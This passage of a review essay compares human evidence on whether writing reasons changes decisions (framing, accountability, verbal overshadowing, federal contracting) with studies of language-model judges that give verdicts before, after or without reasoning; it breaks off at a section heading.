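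The experiments by Liu and by Zenker and colleagues also do not reproduce the usual order of an appeal, in which the judge votes, writes and can still change the vote. An experimenter could record each judge's tentative verdict, randomly assign some judges to draft an opinion supporting their verdict and others to spend the same time rereading the file, and then ask all of them for a final verdict. If drafting caused more switches than rereading, especially in cases where the law supports only one side, that would be good evidence for the justification constraint. However, asking for a tentative verdict may itself make judges reluctant to change it, though a vote at conference may have the same effect.

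## Reason-giving by lay people and government officials

Most psychological research on giving reasons has used students as participants, because they are far easier to recruit than judges. These studies involve simpler choices than a lawsuit does, but they often have larger samples than studies of judges.

Many of these studies use a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the government can choose between two programmes. One will save exactly 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But if the problem says that 400 people will die under the first programme, most people prefer the gamble. This is a framing effect, in which rewording the options changes people's choices even though the outcomes are the same.

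In 1997 Winston Sieck and Frank Yates published three experiments on framing. According to Oldfather, people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by the wording in all three. Sieck and Yates suggested that writers have to rework the information they were given, and so notice things that the wording had hidden. For example, someone explaining why it is good to save 200 of 600 people may realise that the other 400 will die.

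LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, point out that the benefit of giving reasons appeared only when people had to spend 50 minutes on a problem before choosing, and not consistently even then. Among people who gave a rationale, the two wordings of the disease problem still produced answers 18 percentage points apart. The long wait might also have weakened the effect of wording without any writing, a problem shared by Liu's experiment with the bribe.

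LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a broader test, using seven framing problems and 365 Princeton students. Half the students had to add a brief rationale to each choice. On the disease problem, 28% of students chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the framing effect on any of the seven problems. On the problem about choosing surgery or radiation for cancer, the wording had a significant effect only on students who gave a rationale. That difference could easily be chance, given how many comparisons they made.

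The two sets of results may be compatible, because writing at length before choosing may help even if a one-line explanation does not. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked for the choice and the rationale in the same sentence, so students knew they had to explain themselves but could choose first and add a line afterwards.

### Knowing in advance that you will have to explain

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. They distinguish people who know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves from people who find out only afterwards. People who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already chosen. The verdict-first judges in Liu's crash case were mostly in that position.

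Advance warning doesn't always help either. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) quotes Lerner and Tetlock as saying that it will not reduce a bias if "no new ways of solving the problem come into awareness". That fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, who saw only one version of each problem and may never have thought of the other. Accountability can even make a bias worse if one choice looks easier to justify.

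A judge has an advantage over those students because the two sides describe the same facts differently. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested something similar by showing 292 other students both versions of two problems, with unrelated tasks in between. On the disease problem, 79% of the students who most enjoyed thinking gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of the others. But the first version influenced both groups equally. The students who most enjoyed thinking were better at sticking to their first answer, which may have been a product of the wording. A judge who reads one side's brief first could likewise stick to a view shaped by its wording, and write a consistent opinion based on it.

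### Jams, courses and a bank robber

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that writing reasons can do harm, whereas in the studies so far it either helped or did little. They asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already assessed. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' rankings (where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.55 for students who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

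Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can lead people to rely on poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

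The jam result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they had to rely on memory. The MIT Press Reader notes that five students in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion. It is also debatable whether a student who disagrees with an expert about jam has made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that thinking about reasons can change a preference without making it worse.

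Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, repeated the course study with some changes. According to Oldfather's summary, they concluded that introspection does harm when it draws attention away from the most relevant information. On that view, introspection should not harm a person who starts with the right reasons.

Schooler had already found a similar problem with memory for faces. In 1990 he and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber in writing. Those people were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up, an effect Schooler called verbal overshadowing. People who put a face into words focus on easily described features, such as the nose or the hair, and neglect how the features fit together.

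This finding has held up in a much more demanding test than the jam study. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which all registered their plans in advance. Volunteers watched the original video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. Describing the robber lowered accuracy by only 4 points. But the organisers had accidentally put the crossword after the description, when the experiment they meant to copy had it before. When 22 of the laboratories corrected the order, so that people described the robber immediately before the line-up, the description lowered accuracy by 16 points. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, called the results "unequivocal support" for the effect.

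Describing the robber may have made people more cautious without damaging their memory. When they made a mistake, they were more likely than people who had not described him to say that he was not in the line-up, rather than pick the wrong man. The robber was always there, so caution could only lower their scores, but it could have protected an innocent suspect if the police had arrested the wrong man.

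Oldfather reports that people also solved fewer puzzles that require a sudden insight when they had to describe their thinking, although describing it did not affect their performance on logic problems. In one insight puzzle, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope only half as long as he needs, by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The puzzle is how he did this, and the answer is that he unravelled the rope lengthwise. Language models also do worse on some tasks when they reason before answering.

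The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that people should leave complex decisions to the unconscious mind, and Oldfather drew on this theory in 2008. In an early study, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted, compared with 25% after deliberate thought. Many researchers, including Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) in *The unconscious thought advantage*, failed to reproduce the advantage. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had thought about it, been distracted or answered at once. Verbal overshadowing is therefore a stronger argument against writing reasons than the theory of unconscious thought.

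### Written reasons or a calculation

Chen and Libgober compared two requirements for US regulators. Agencies must explain the rules they make, and for major rules they must also do a cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the benefits where possible and subtracts the costs. Supporters say this analysis protects officials from biases in their thinking.

Chen and Libgober tested whether explaining a view changes the policy people choose, using samples that matched US adults by age, gender, ethnicity and region. Before choosing a policy, some people had to explain their view in a few sentences. Others did a simple cost-benefit calculation, did both or did neither. One scenario was a highway bill that would cost $15 billion and shorten 10 billion journeys by half an hour each. People assigned the calculation stated how much they would pay to shorten one journey, multiplied that by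 10 billion and subtracted the cost, but they could ignore the result when choosing. An answer of $2 gave a net benefit of $5 billion, and an answer of $1 gave a net loss of $5 billion.

To measure party loyalty, Chen and Libgober told some people that their own party supported the bill and others that the opposing party did. They measured framing with a version of the disease problem. To test whether people responded to the size of a benefit, they used a third scenario in which a crop insurance programme would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs.

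| Test | People | Gap without either exercise | Change with written reasons | Change with cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1,975 | 28.3 points | −4.4 | −9.5 |
| Party loyalty | 4,679 | 29.7 points | about 0 | −10.9 |
| Number of jobs | 1,171 | 0.2 points | +10.1 | +5.3 |

A larger gap is an improvement in the jobs test, because a programme that creates five times as many jobs should attract more support. Written reasons seem to have helped people notice the number, though the result falls just short of statistical significance. The reduction in the framing effect from written reasons could easily be due to chance. The two reductions from cost-benefit analysis are clearer, but the one in framing came mainly from people who did both exercises. The framing gap was 12.9 points among people who did both and 26.8 among those who did neither, and neither exercise did much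 alone.

Party loyalty is the bias most like that of a judge who wants one side to win, and written reasons did not reduce it. Chen and Libgober suggest that people could fall back on a vague but plausible reason for backing their party. We would expect this if the justification constraint depends on how hard it is to find acceptable reasons, since anyone can praise a highway for creating jobs or criticise it for its cost. The calculation made this harder by specifying what people had to consider. Oldfather similarly proposes requiring judges to address particular factors instead of explaining their decisions in general terms.

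The calculation also seems to have reduced bias when people did it badly. The effects of framing and party loyalty fell at least as much among people whose answers were internally inconsistent as among those whose answers were consistent. These groups were small, so the evidence is only suggestive. If it holds up, the exercise made choices less biased by directing people's attention to costs and benefits, even when their choices did not follow from their sums.

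Some evidence suggests that expecting to explain a judgment can reduce party loyalty. Chen and Libgober cite a 2014 study of attitudes to an energy law, in which researchers urged people to be even-handed and told them they would have to justify their judgments. This substantially reduced the influence of party cues. We can't tell how much of the reduction came from the warning and how much from the plea to be fair.

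A few sentences typed into an online survey are also a poor test of what officials do. The participants had no expertise, no superior to satisfy and no court that might reject their reasons. Some dropped out before finishing, and in two of the experiments this was especially common among people who had to do both exercises. Including dropouts who had already made a choice barely changed the results.

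### Contracts that needed a justification

In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) studied real decisions by US contracting officials. The officials had to give reasons for awarding certain federal contracts without competition, but only if the contract was worth more than a statutory threshold. They did not have to give reasons if they opened the contract to competition.

A simple comparison of large contracts before and after the rule would be misleading, because competition might have been increasing anyway. Stiglitz therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among contracts that the rule did not cover. Suppose that competition rose from 20% to 35% of contracts above the threshold, and from 22% to 27% of those below it. With these invented figures:

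Effect of the rule = (35 − 20) − (27 − 22) = 10 percentage points

The calculation assumes that, without the rule, competition would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If another policy had encouraged competition only for large contracts, the estimated effect of requiring reasons would wrongly include the effect of that policy.

Stiglitz found that requiring officials to give reasons made them substantially more likely to open contracts to competition, which was the statute's purpose. The requirement also seems to have reduced the number of contracts awarded and changed which kinds of firms received them. This is stronger evidence than a survey would be that requiring reasons can change what officials do.

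Stiglitz also tried comparing contracts just above the threshold with those just below it. This works only if contracts fall on either side more or less by chance, but sophisticated entities were sorting them around the threshold. An entity could avoid the requirement by, for example, keeping a contract slightly below the limit or splitting a large one in two. Stiglitz takes the sorting as further evidence that the requirement mattered, since nobody would bother to avoid a formality that placed no burden on them. Wald's colleagues similarly avoided a burden when they accepted an unwelcome result on condition that it set no precedent.

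Sorting can also exaggerate the rise in competition. Suppose each side of the threshold has 100 contracts, 20 of them competitive, and 10 uncompetitive contracts above the threshold then shrink to just below it. The competitive share rises to 22% above the threshold (20 of 90) and falls to 18% below it (20 of 110). The difference-in-differences calculation would show a rise of 4 percentage points, even though no contract had become competitive. Some of the rise that Stiglitz found might have come from sorting, although the rule would still have changed the size of the contracts.

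None of this shows what the officials were thinking. An official might have held a competition because she could find no good reason to avoid one. She might also have had a good reason but not wanted the paperwork, or worried about how it would look in public. In each case the requirement changed her decision without her writing any reasons. Stiglitz's study therefore helps to show whether decisions would differ without a duty to give reasons, but not whether officials' stated reasons are sincere.

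The rule probably had a larger effect because it applied to only one of the choices. An appeal judge who writes a full opinion has to explain the result whichever side wins, so she can't avoid work by favoring one side. A closer parallel would be a rule that judges must explain a sentence only if it departs from a guideline. Judges might then depart from the guideline less often, even if they could easily justify doing so.

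### Which legal questions resemble these tasks

Writing should help most with questions that a judge can answer by applying rules in order. To decide whether someone sued in time, for example, a judge must find out when the filing period began, count the days and check for exceptions. Oldfather compares legal reasoning of this kind to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. People solve it better when they explain their moves aloud.

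Judging a witness's credibility is like recognizing a face or rating a jam, in that a judge may form an impression from many small details of how the witness speaks and reacts, but find it easier to write about one mistaken date. The judge might then give the date too much weight. Zenker and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because the Swedish judges read about a witness's criminal record and never saw him testify.

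Writing out reasons may also make people worse at comparing a case with a precedent, which is among the most characteristic tasks in legal reasoning. Sieck and colleagues asked people to judge how similar stories were, and those who had to justify their answers in writing paid more attention to superficial similarities and less to the underlying structure. A judge might likewise compare a motorcyclist rushing his wife to hospital with other careless motorcyclists rather than with other people who caused harm in an emergency, which would be a better comparison. Sieck and colleagues thought that more precise justifications might reduce the problem. In court, the opposing lawyer can also point out the better comparison.

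Oldfather reports that people who know a subject well are less likely to be misled by reflecting on it. Expertise should therefore protect an experienced judge more when working with precedents than when deciding whether a stranger is lying. Oldfather also suggests that this effect might help explain why American juries give no reasons, while a federal judge who tries a case without a jury must state findings of fact.

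## Language-model judges that reason before or after the verdict

Benjamin buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one chatbot says he spent $115 and another says $295. Both are wrong, since 100 + 90 + 90 = 280. Suppose a language-model judge has to decide whether the second answer gives the correct total. A developer can ask for the verdict in three ways:

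| Order | What the prompt asks for | A correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-first | An explanation, then true or false | "The books cost 100 + 90 + 90 = 280, but the answer says 295. False." |
| Verdict-first | True or false, then an explanation | "False. The books cost 100 + 90 + 90 = 280, but the answer says 295." |
| Verdict-only | True or false and nothing else | "False." |

Only the first prompt lets a model without hidden reasoning do the sum before it answers.

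When GPT-4 compared the two chatbots, the prompt asked for an explanation before the final verdict. GPT-4 began the explanation by declaring the $295 answer correct, then listed the right amounts, 100, 90 and 90, and added them up to 295. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the question on its own, it correctly answered 280. In effect, GPT-4 reached its verdict before giving reasons, and the sum was a rationalisation.

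### How reasoning first became the usual advice

Zheng and colleagues gave some of the earliest evidence that a judge should reason before giving its verdict. GPT-4's failures on mathematics questions fell from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself. But the original prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the experiment doesn't compare reasoning first with either of the other orders.

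Even with the new prompt, GPT-4 could see both answers while it solved the problem, and it often repeated their mistakes. Zheng and colleagues then had it solve each problem in a separate request and showed it that solution when it judged the answers. Failures fell to 3 in 20.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared the two orders directly by asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings either before or after giving them. They found no significant difference in how closely the ratings matched human ratings. They advised developers always to ask for an explanation, and suggested averaging ratings from both orders.

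Later work often kept the advice to explain but put the explanation before the score. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Chiang and Lee for analysing a text before scoring it, and reports an improvement over scoring directly. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) gives the usual argument for this order, that a model which scores first may get the score wrong and then write an explanation to justify it.

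Other early tests disagreed with one another. In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023), asking ChatGPT for reasons before a score slightly lowered its performance. Its comments were mostly negative, and the paper suggests that the scores then followed the comments more than the text, which made the scores lower and harder to tell apart. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), which tested judgments of conversations, analysing first did better than rating first on 85% of the measures, and ratings given first did not always match the reasons that followed.

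The order of reasons and score can also raise or lower a judge's scores. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave 25 sets of dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. If every score fell by the same two points, the ranking would not change, so a developer can't use these averages to choose an order.

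Depending on how it was trained, a model can judge better when it gives its verdict before its reasons. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), a model trained to grade essays did consistently better when it gave the score before the rationale. It had learned from rationales written by another model that had been given the score. Such rationales may explain a score well but not help much in finding one.

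### All three orders in one experiment

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reason-first, verdict-first and verdict-only judges on answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the judge checked the answer against each one in a separate request. One example criterion in the prompt is whether the answer tells an unconscious person to go to hospital.

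Two small models wrote answers in two subjects. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B, a weak model from Alibaba, and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. This gave eight settings, one for each combination of answering model, subject and judge. Zhang and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of three stronger models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If two of those three make the same mistake, it counts as the right verdict, and GPT-OSS-120B comes from the same family as the stronger judge.

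| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Verdict matches the majority of the stronger models | Verdict-first best in 5 of 8 settings |
| Explanation supports the verdict | Verdict-first beat reason-first in 7 of 8 |
| Verdict survives a stricter or looser standard of evidence | Verdict-first best in 7 of 8 |
| Verdict stays the same when the judge decides again | Verdict-only best overall |

The accuracy result is weak. If the three orders were equally good and the eight settings independent, verdict-first would still come top in five or more settings about 9% of the time. The settings also share judges and subjects, so they aren't independent.

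Verdict-first judges were more generous than reason-first ones. They correctly passed more of the criteria that an answer satisfied, but also wrongly passed more of those it failed. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how many criteria the answers satisfy. In an invented example, a reason-first judge correctly marks 80% of satisfied criteria and 80% of failed ones, while a verdict-first judge correctly marks 90% and 70%. If the answers satisfy 60 of 100 criteria, the verdict-first judge gets 82 right and the reason-first judge gets 80. If the answers satisfy only 40, the verdict-first judge gets 78 right, while the reason-first judge still gets 80. In both cases, the two judges give different verdicts on at least 10 criteria.

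Neither order is generous in general. GPT-4.1 mini moved the other way in Mahmud's test and passed more circuits when it reasoned first.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Explanations written after the verdict did so more often, but rationalisation would produce the same result, since a model that has already printed "true" can pick out whatever supports it. A judge that reasons first can write a sensible critique and still give the wrong verdict. Some criteria made this mistake easy because they described faults. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, the right verdict is "false", but a weak judge that has just praised the answer may print "true".

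In the third test, Zhang and colleagues told the judges either to count only what an answer says directly or to count whatever it reasonably implies. They treat an unchanged verdict as a sign of robustness, but a good judge should sometimes change its verdict when told to be stricter. A judge that has to answer at once may keep its verdict just because it is ignoring the instruction.

### Whether a poor critique misleads the judge

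Developers also use a judge's verdicts to train other models, by rewarding answers that satisfy more criteria. Zhang and colleagues trained two models with each judge and gave each model four tests, for 16 comparisons. The verdict-first judge produced the best model, or tied for best, in 12 of them. These were all eight comparisons with the weak judge, but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B.

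Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then reaches a wrong verdict by anchoring on it. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when three copies of a model debated which of two answers was better. One copy wrongly stated that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two built on the claim, and the debate ended in the wrong verdict.

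Anchoring does not seem to be the whole explanation. Verdict-only judges don't write a critique before deciding either, so they should have done as well as verdict-first ones. But over all eight comparisons with the weak judge, verdict-first beat reason-first every time, while verdict-only beat it four times, tied once and lost three times. Verdict-only nearly matched verdict-first in one case, where a trained model scored 0.302 on a science test with the weak judge reasoning first, 0.340 with verdict-only and 0.346 with verdict-first.

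The advantage may not last as models grow. When Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both judge and trainee, the reason-first model had a slightly higher average score across four tests than the verdict-first model. Verdict-first won three of the tests by between 0.001 and 0.009 and lost the fourth by 0.035. Zhang and colleagues took the three wins as support for verdict-first.

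### An explanation that comes after the verdict

Verdict-first beat verdict-only in 12 of the 16 training comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. This is some evidence that having to give reasons can improve a decision even when the reasons play no part in it. Consistent with this, Chiang and Lee recommended asking for an explanation and found that it hardly mattered whether it came before or after the rating.

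A court judge has to worry about critical readers, but it is less clear why explaining would make a model's verdicts more careful. Asking for an explanation may make the model's output more like that of people who explain their grades, and those people tend to grade carefully, but nobody has tested this here.

The wording of the prompts could also be responsible. The verdict-only prompt told the judge to return an empty explanation field. In one setting, GPT-OSS-20B gave all eight answers to a question the same reward 39% of the time under that prompt, against 6% with reasons first and 8% with the verdict first. Such a large change from a small difference in instructions suggests that something about the prompt interfered with the judge's scoring. Most of the differences in the trained models' scores were between 0 and 0.02, about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

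### Removing the explanation altogether

Feng and colleagues measured consistency without deciding which verdicts were right. Thirteen judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. The ordinary prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, while a second version forbade the explanation. The two answers in an easy pair came from models of very different ability, and those in a hard pair came from a single good model.

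Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs, but only 7 did on hard ones. These figures give the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict:

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
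| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Weaker judges generally lost the most, but GPT-4o mini improved on both sets, and Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest, barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady, perhaps because it is a reasoning model and still produced hidden reasoning.

When judges gave no explanations on mathematics questions, 12 of the 13 became less consistent on the easy pairs, but 9 became more consistent on the hard ones. In an easy pair, one answer is often right and the other wrong, so working through them helps. The answers in a hard pair come from a single good model and often agree, so a judge that replies at once may call a tie both times, which counts as perfect consistency even if one answer is better. A judge that has to explain its verdict may look for a difference and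 find a new one each time.

Reasons helped more when the judge fixed them in advance. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers. This cut its inconsistency by 16% and removed 11% of the contradictions in its rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Unlike an explanation written for one pair, a fixed list of criteria binds the model when it judges the next, much as Schauer says a published reason commits a court in later cases.

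### One line of reasoning out of many

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models score answers from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of every score. A judge might give one answer a 40% chance of a 6, 35% of a 7 and 25% of an 8, and another answer a 50% chance of a 6, 40% of a 5 and 10% of a 4. It would print a 6 for both, but their average scores are 6.85 and 5.4.

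When Wang and colleagues used the average, judges that gave only a verdict beat those that reasoned first in 30 of 40 comparisons. Using the printed score instead could reverse the result. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with the printed score but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% with the average.

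Reasoning first had narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half, because a model that writes an argument commits itself to that argument. For a case x, the chance that a reason-first judge ends on verdict v is an average over every line of reasoning r that it might write:

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

Each run shows only one line of reasoning, r. Suppose three-quarters of the possible lines lead firmly to A and the rest firmly to B. Every run will look certain, yet two runs will disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A verdict-only judge that gives A the same 75% probability, and always prints its likelier verdict, will print A every time. This may be why verdict-only judges gave the most consistent verdicts across repeated runs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and in Yorke's.

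Weak judges needed to reason when they had to choose between two answers in one request. Without reasoning, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one test. Zhang and colleagues' weak judge did worse with reasoning, but it had only one criterion to check at a time. In *PRIMEAPE*, too, rationales helped only when judges assessed all the criteria at once. It seems that writing out reasons helps a weak judge when the task is more than it can manage in one step, and otherwise mostly gives it a chance to make mistakes.

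A judge can answer a related question before its verdict instead of writing out its reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations that AI systems gave for denying a request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated the overall quality of each explanation, sometimes after rating whether following it would get the request approved. The score is how often a good explanation got a higher rating than a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. Luna scored 0.94 when it rated the chance of approval first and 0.89 when it rated only quality.

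When language-model judges were asked only whether the stated reasons were true, they passed nearly everything. Chen and Libgober found something similar in people, who were less biased after making a specific calculation than after writing general reasons.

### Verdicts that don't come first

GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may have worked through each criterion before printing a verdict, even when the verdict was meant to come first. If it did, all three of Zhang and colleagues' orders were reason-first for that judge. They turned thinking off for a later set of experiments but don't state the setting for these. Order made less difference to GPT-OSS-20B than to Qwen2.5-3B. Hidden reasoning would produce that difference, but so would stronger judges being less sensitive to order. Qwen2.5-3B is therefore the cleaner test, though few developers would now choose it as a judge.

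The order also made little difference to Mahmud's five models with hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning does seem to make a judge's verdicts more consistent, as happened when Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B from low to high.

A judge without hidden reasoning can still write something else before its verdict. To save compute, developers often read only the probabilities of the first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict at that point mostly returned whichever answer was shown first. Over 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions,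 so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Judges that did state a verdict first sometimes reached the opposite verdict in the reasoning that followed, as Gemma 4 did with the XOR circuit. This happened on up to 5.5% of pairs.

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) describes a design with four versions that keep these cases separate. In the first, the software lets the model output only a label. In the second, an ordinary model writes an analysis and then a score. In the third, a reasoning model uses its built-in reasoning. In the fourth, the model analyses the text in one request and scores it in the next. The first version guarantees that no reasoning appears before the label, but Villuri and colleagues' results suggest that some models judge badly when software forces them to answer immediately.

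### Tasks on which reasoning does harm

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that chain of thought can make models worse at tasks where thinking also makes people worse. For example, people recognise a face less well after describing it in words.

According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks, and little or not at all with most others. This fits the judging results fairly well, since working through the problem helped with sums and circuits, while the evidence on essays, dialogues and general quality is mixed.

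Reasoning does not always help on symbolic tasks, however. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving the individual characters in a text, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. It made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks where the model was already almost always correct. When a model already gets almost everything right, reasoning has little room to improve its answers and can still change a correct answer to a wrong one.

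On the common-sense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant, because they could reconsider an overly literal first reading. But it sometimes made answers worse on trick questions about the scope of a phrase and on simple physics questions, where the first answer was sometimes right.

The length of the reasoning also matters. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy tends to rise as a model reasons for longer, then peaks and falls. Hard questions could produce some of that pattern, since models write more about them and get more of them wrong. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe and found that capping the length of the reasoning reduced failures, so long reasoning itself seems to cause some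 of the errors.

The same paper found that models often skipped the deduction and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. Reasons can therefore come before the verdict and still be a rationalisation, as they were in the bookshop example. Making the models reach their own answer before matching it to an option made this less common. Zheng and colleagues had similar success when they had GPT-4 solve the problem before seeing the chatbots' answers.

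### Which studies count changed verdicts

Most of these studies report averages. Some also count flips, but usually between two runs of the same prompt or two positions of the same answers:

| Study | Main measure | Flips counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Lee | Match with human ratings | None |
| *LLM as a Scorer* | Average score | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy and consistency | Between repeated runs, and between strict and loose standards |
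| Feng and colleagues | Consistency | Between positions of the answers |
| Villuri and colleagues | Accuracy and position bias | Between positions of the answers |
| Yorke | Outcome on each prompt | Between reason-first and verdict-only prompts |

Of these, only Yorke counts how many verdicts change when a judge stops writing reasons, but the prompt that dropped the reasons also dropped other instructions. Zhang and colleagues could make a cleaner count from their existing data, because their judges assessed the same answers under each order. They could match the reason-first and verdict-first verdicts on each criterion, then compare the share that differ with how often each judge's verdicts vary over five runs.

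## Whether a model's verdict is settled before its reasons are written

A model may already favour a verdict before it writes any reasons, in which case the reasons could be a rationalisation even though they come before the verdict on the page. Researchers have three main ways to test for this. They can read the probabilities of the model's first output token to see which verdict it would give immediately. They can examine or alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can also interrupt its reasoning and force it to answer early.

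### Reading the first token

The first token is a poor guide to a model's verdict when the model was not about to give one. Villuri and colleagues told judge models to name the better of two answers with a single character, X or Y. On a set of hard technical questions, Qwen3-8B was about to answer with either character on only 51% of pairs. Changing the permitted characters to 1 and 2 raised that share to 68%.

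Software can force a verdict anyway by ignoring every token except X and Y. Suppose a model is almost certain to begin with "Let's compare", and gives X a probability of 0.02% and Y 0.01%. The software will record a verdict for X. But the model has not compared the answers yet, so its slight preference may come only from a tendency to favour whichever answer is presented first.

A judge that favours the first position will still choose it when the two answers are swapped. When Villuri and colleagues made this swap, the verdict the model was forced to give before reasoning stayed with the same position on 829 pairs, and on 827 of those it was the first. These verdicts reflect position bias rather than a judgment of the answers, so if the model later settles on the other answer, its reasoning has not overturned an earlier judgment.

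Model judges that opened with a verdict sometimes kept writing, although the prompt asked for one character, and occasionally reasoned their way to the other answer. This happened on 5.5% of pairs with Qwen3-4B, 5.4% with Phi-3.5-mini and 2.8% with Qwen3-8B, but never in 300 pairs with Llama 3.1 8B. This is the closest machine parallel to a human judge who changes the verdict while drafting, because the reply contains both the first verdict and the reasons that led away from it. The parallel is still loose, because nobody had required these models to justify their verdicts, and software that reads only the first token would record the verdict the model had abandoned.

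When the reasons come first, the probabilities at the verdict token are misleading in another way. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified the refutation for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Judges often picked a side on claims like this, and Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been almost as probable as the verdict they chose.

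In all 279 replies from the model gpt-oss-120b, the printed verdict had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 replies where the model wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the model had already stated its conclusion in the reasoning, and the verdict token repeated it. The token's high probability therefore doesn't show how certain the model was before it started reasoning.

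Xu also had judges list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling. This reduced the error for three of the four judges, so it evidently changed some verdicts. But a model can also list evidence against a side and still pick that side. When GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on a conflicting claim, it had listed evidence against that side in 18 of 27 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33.

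### Forcing an early answer

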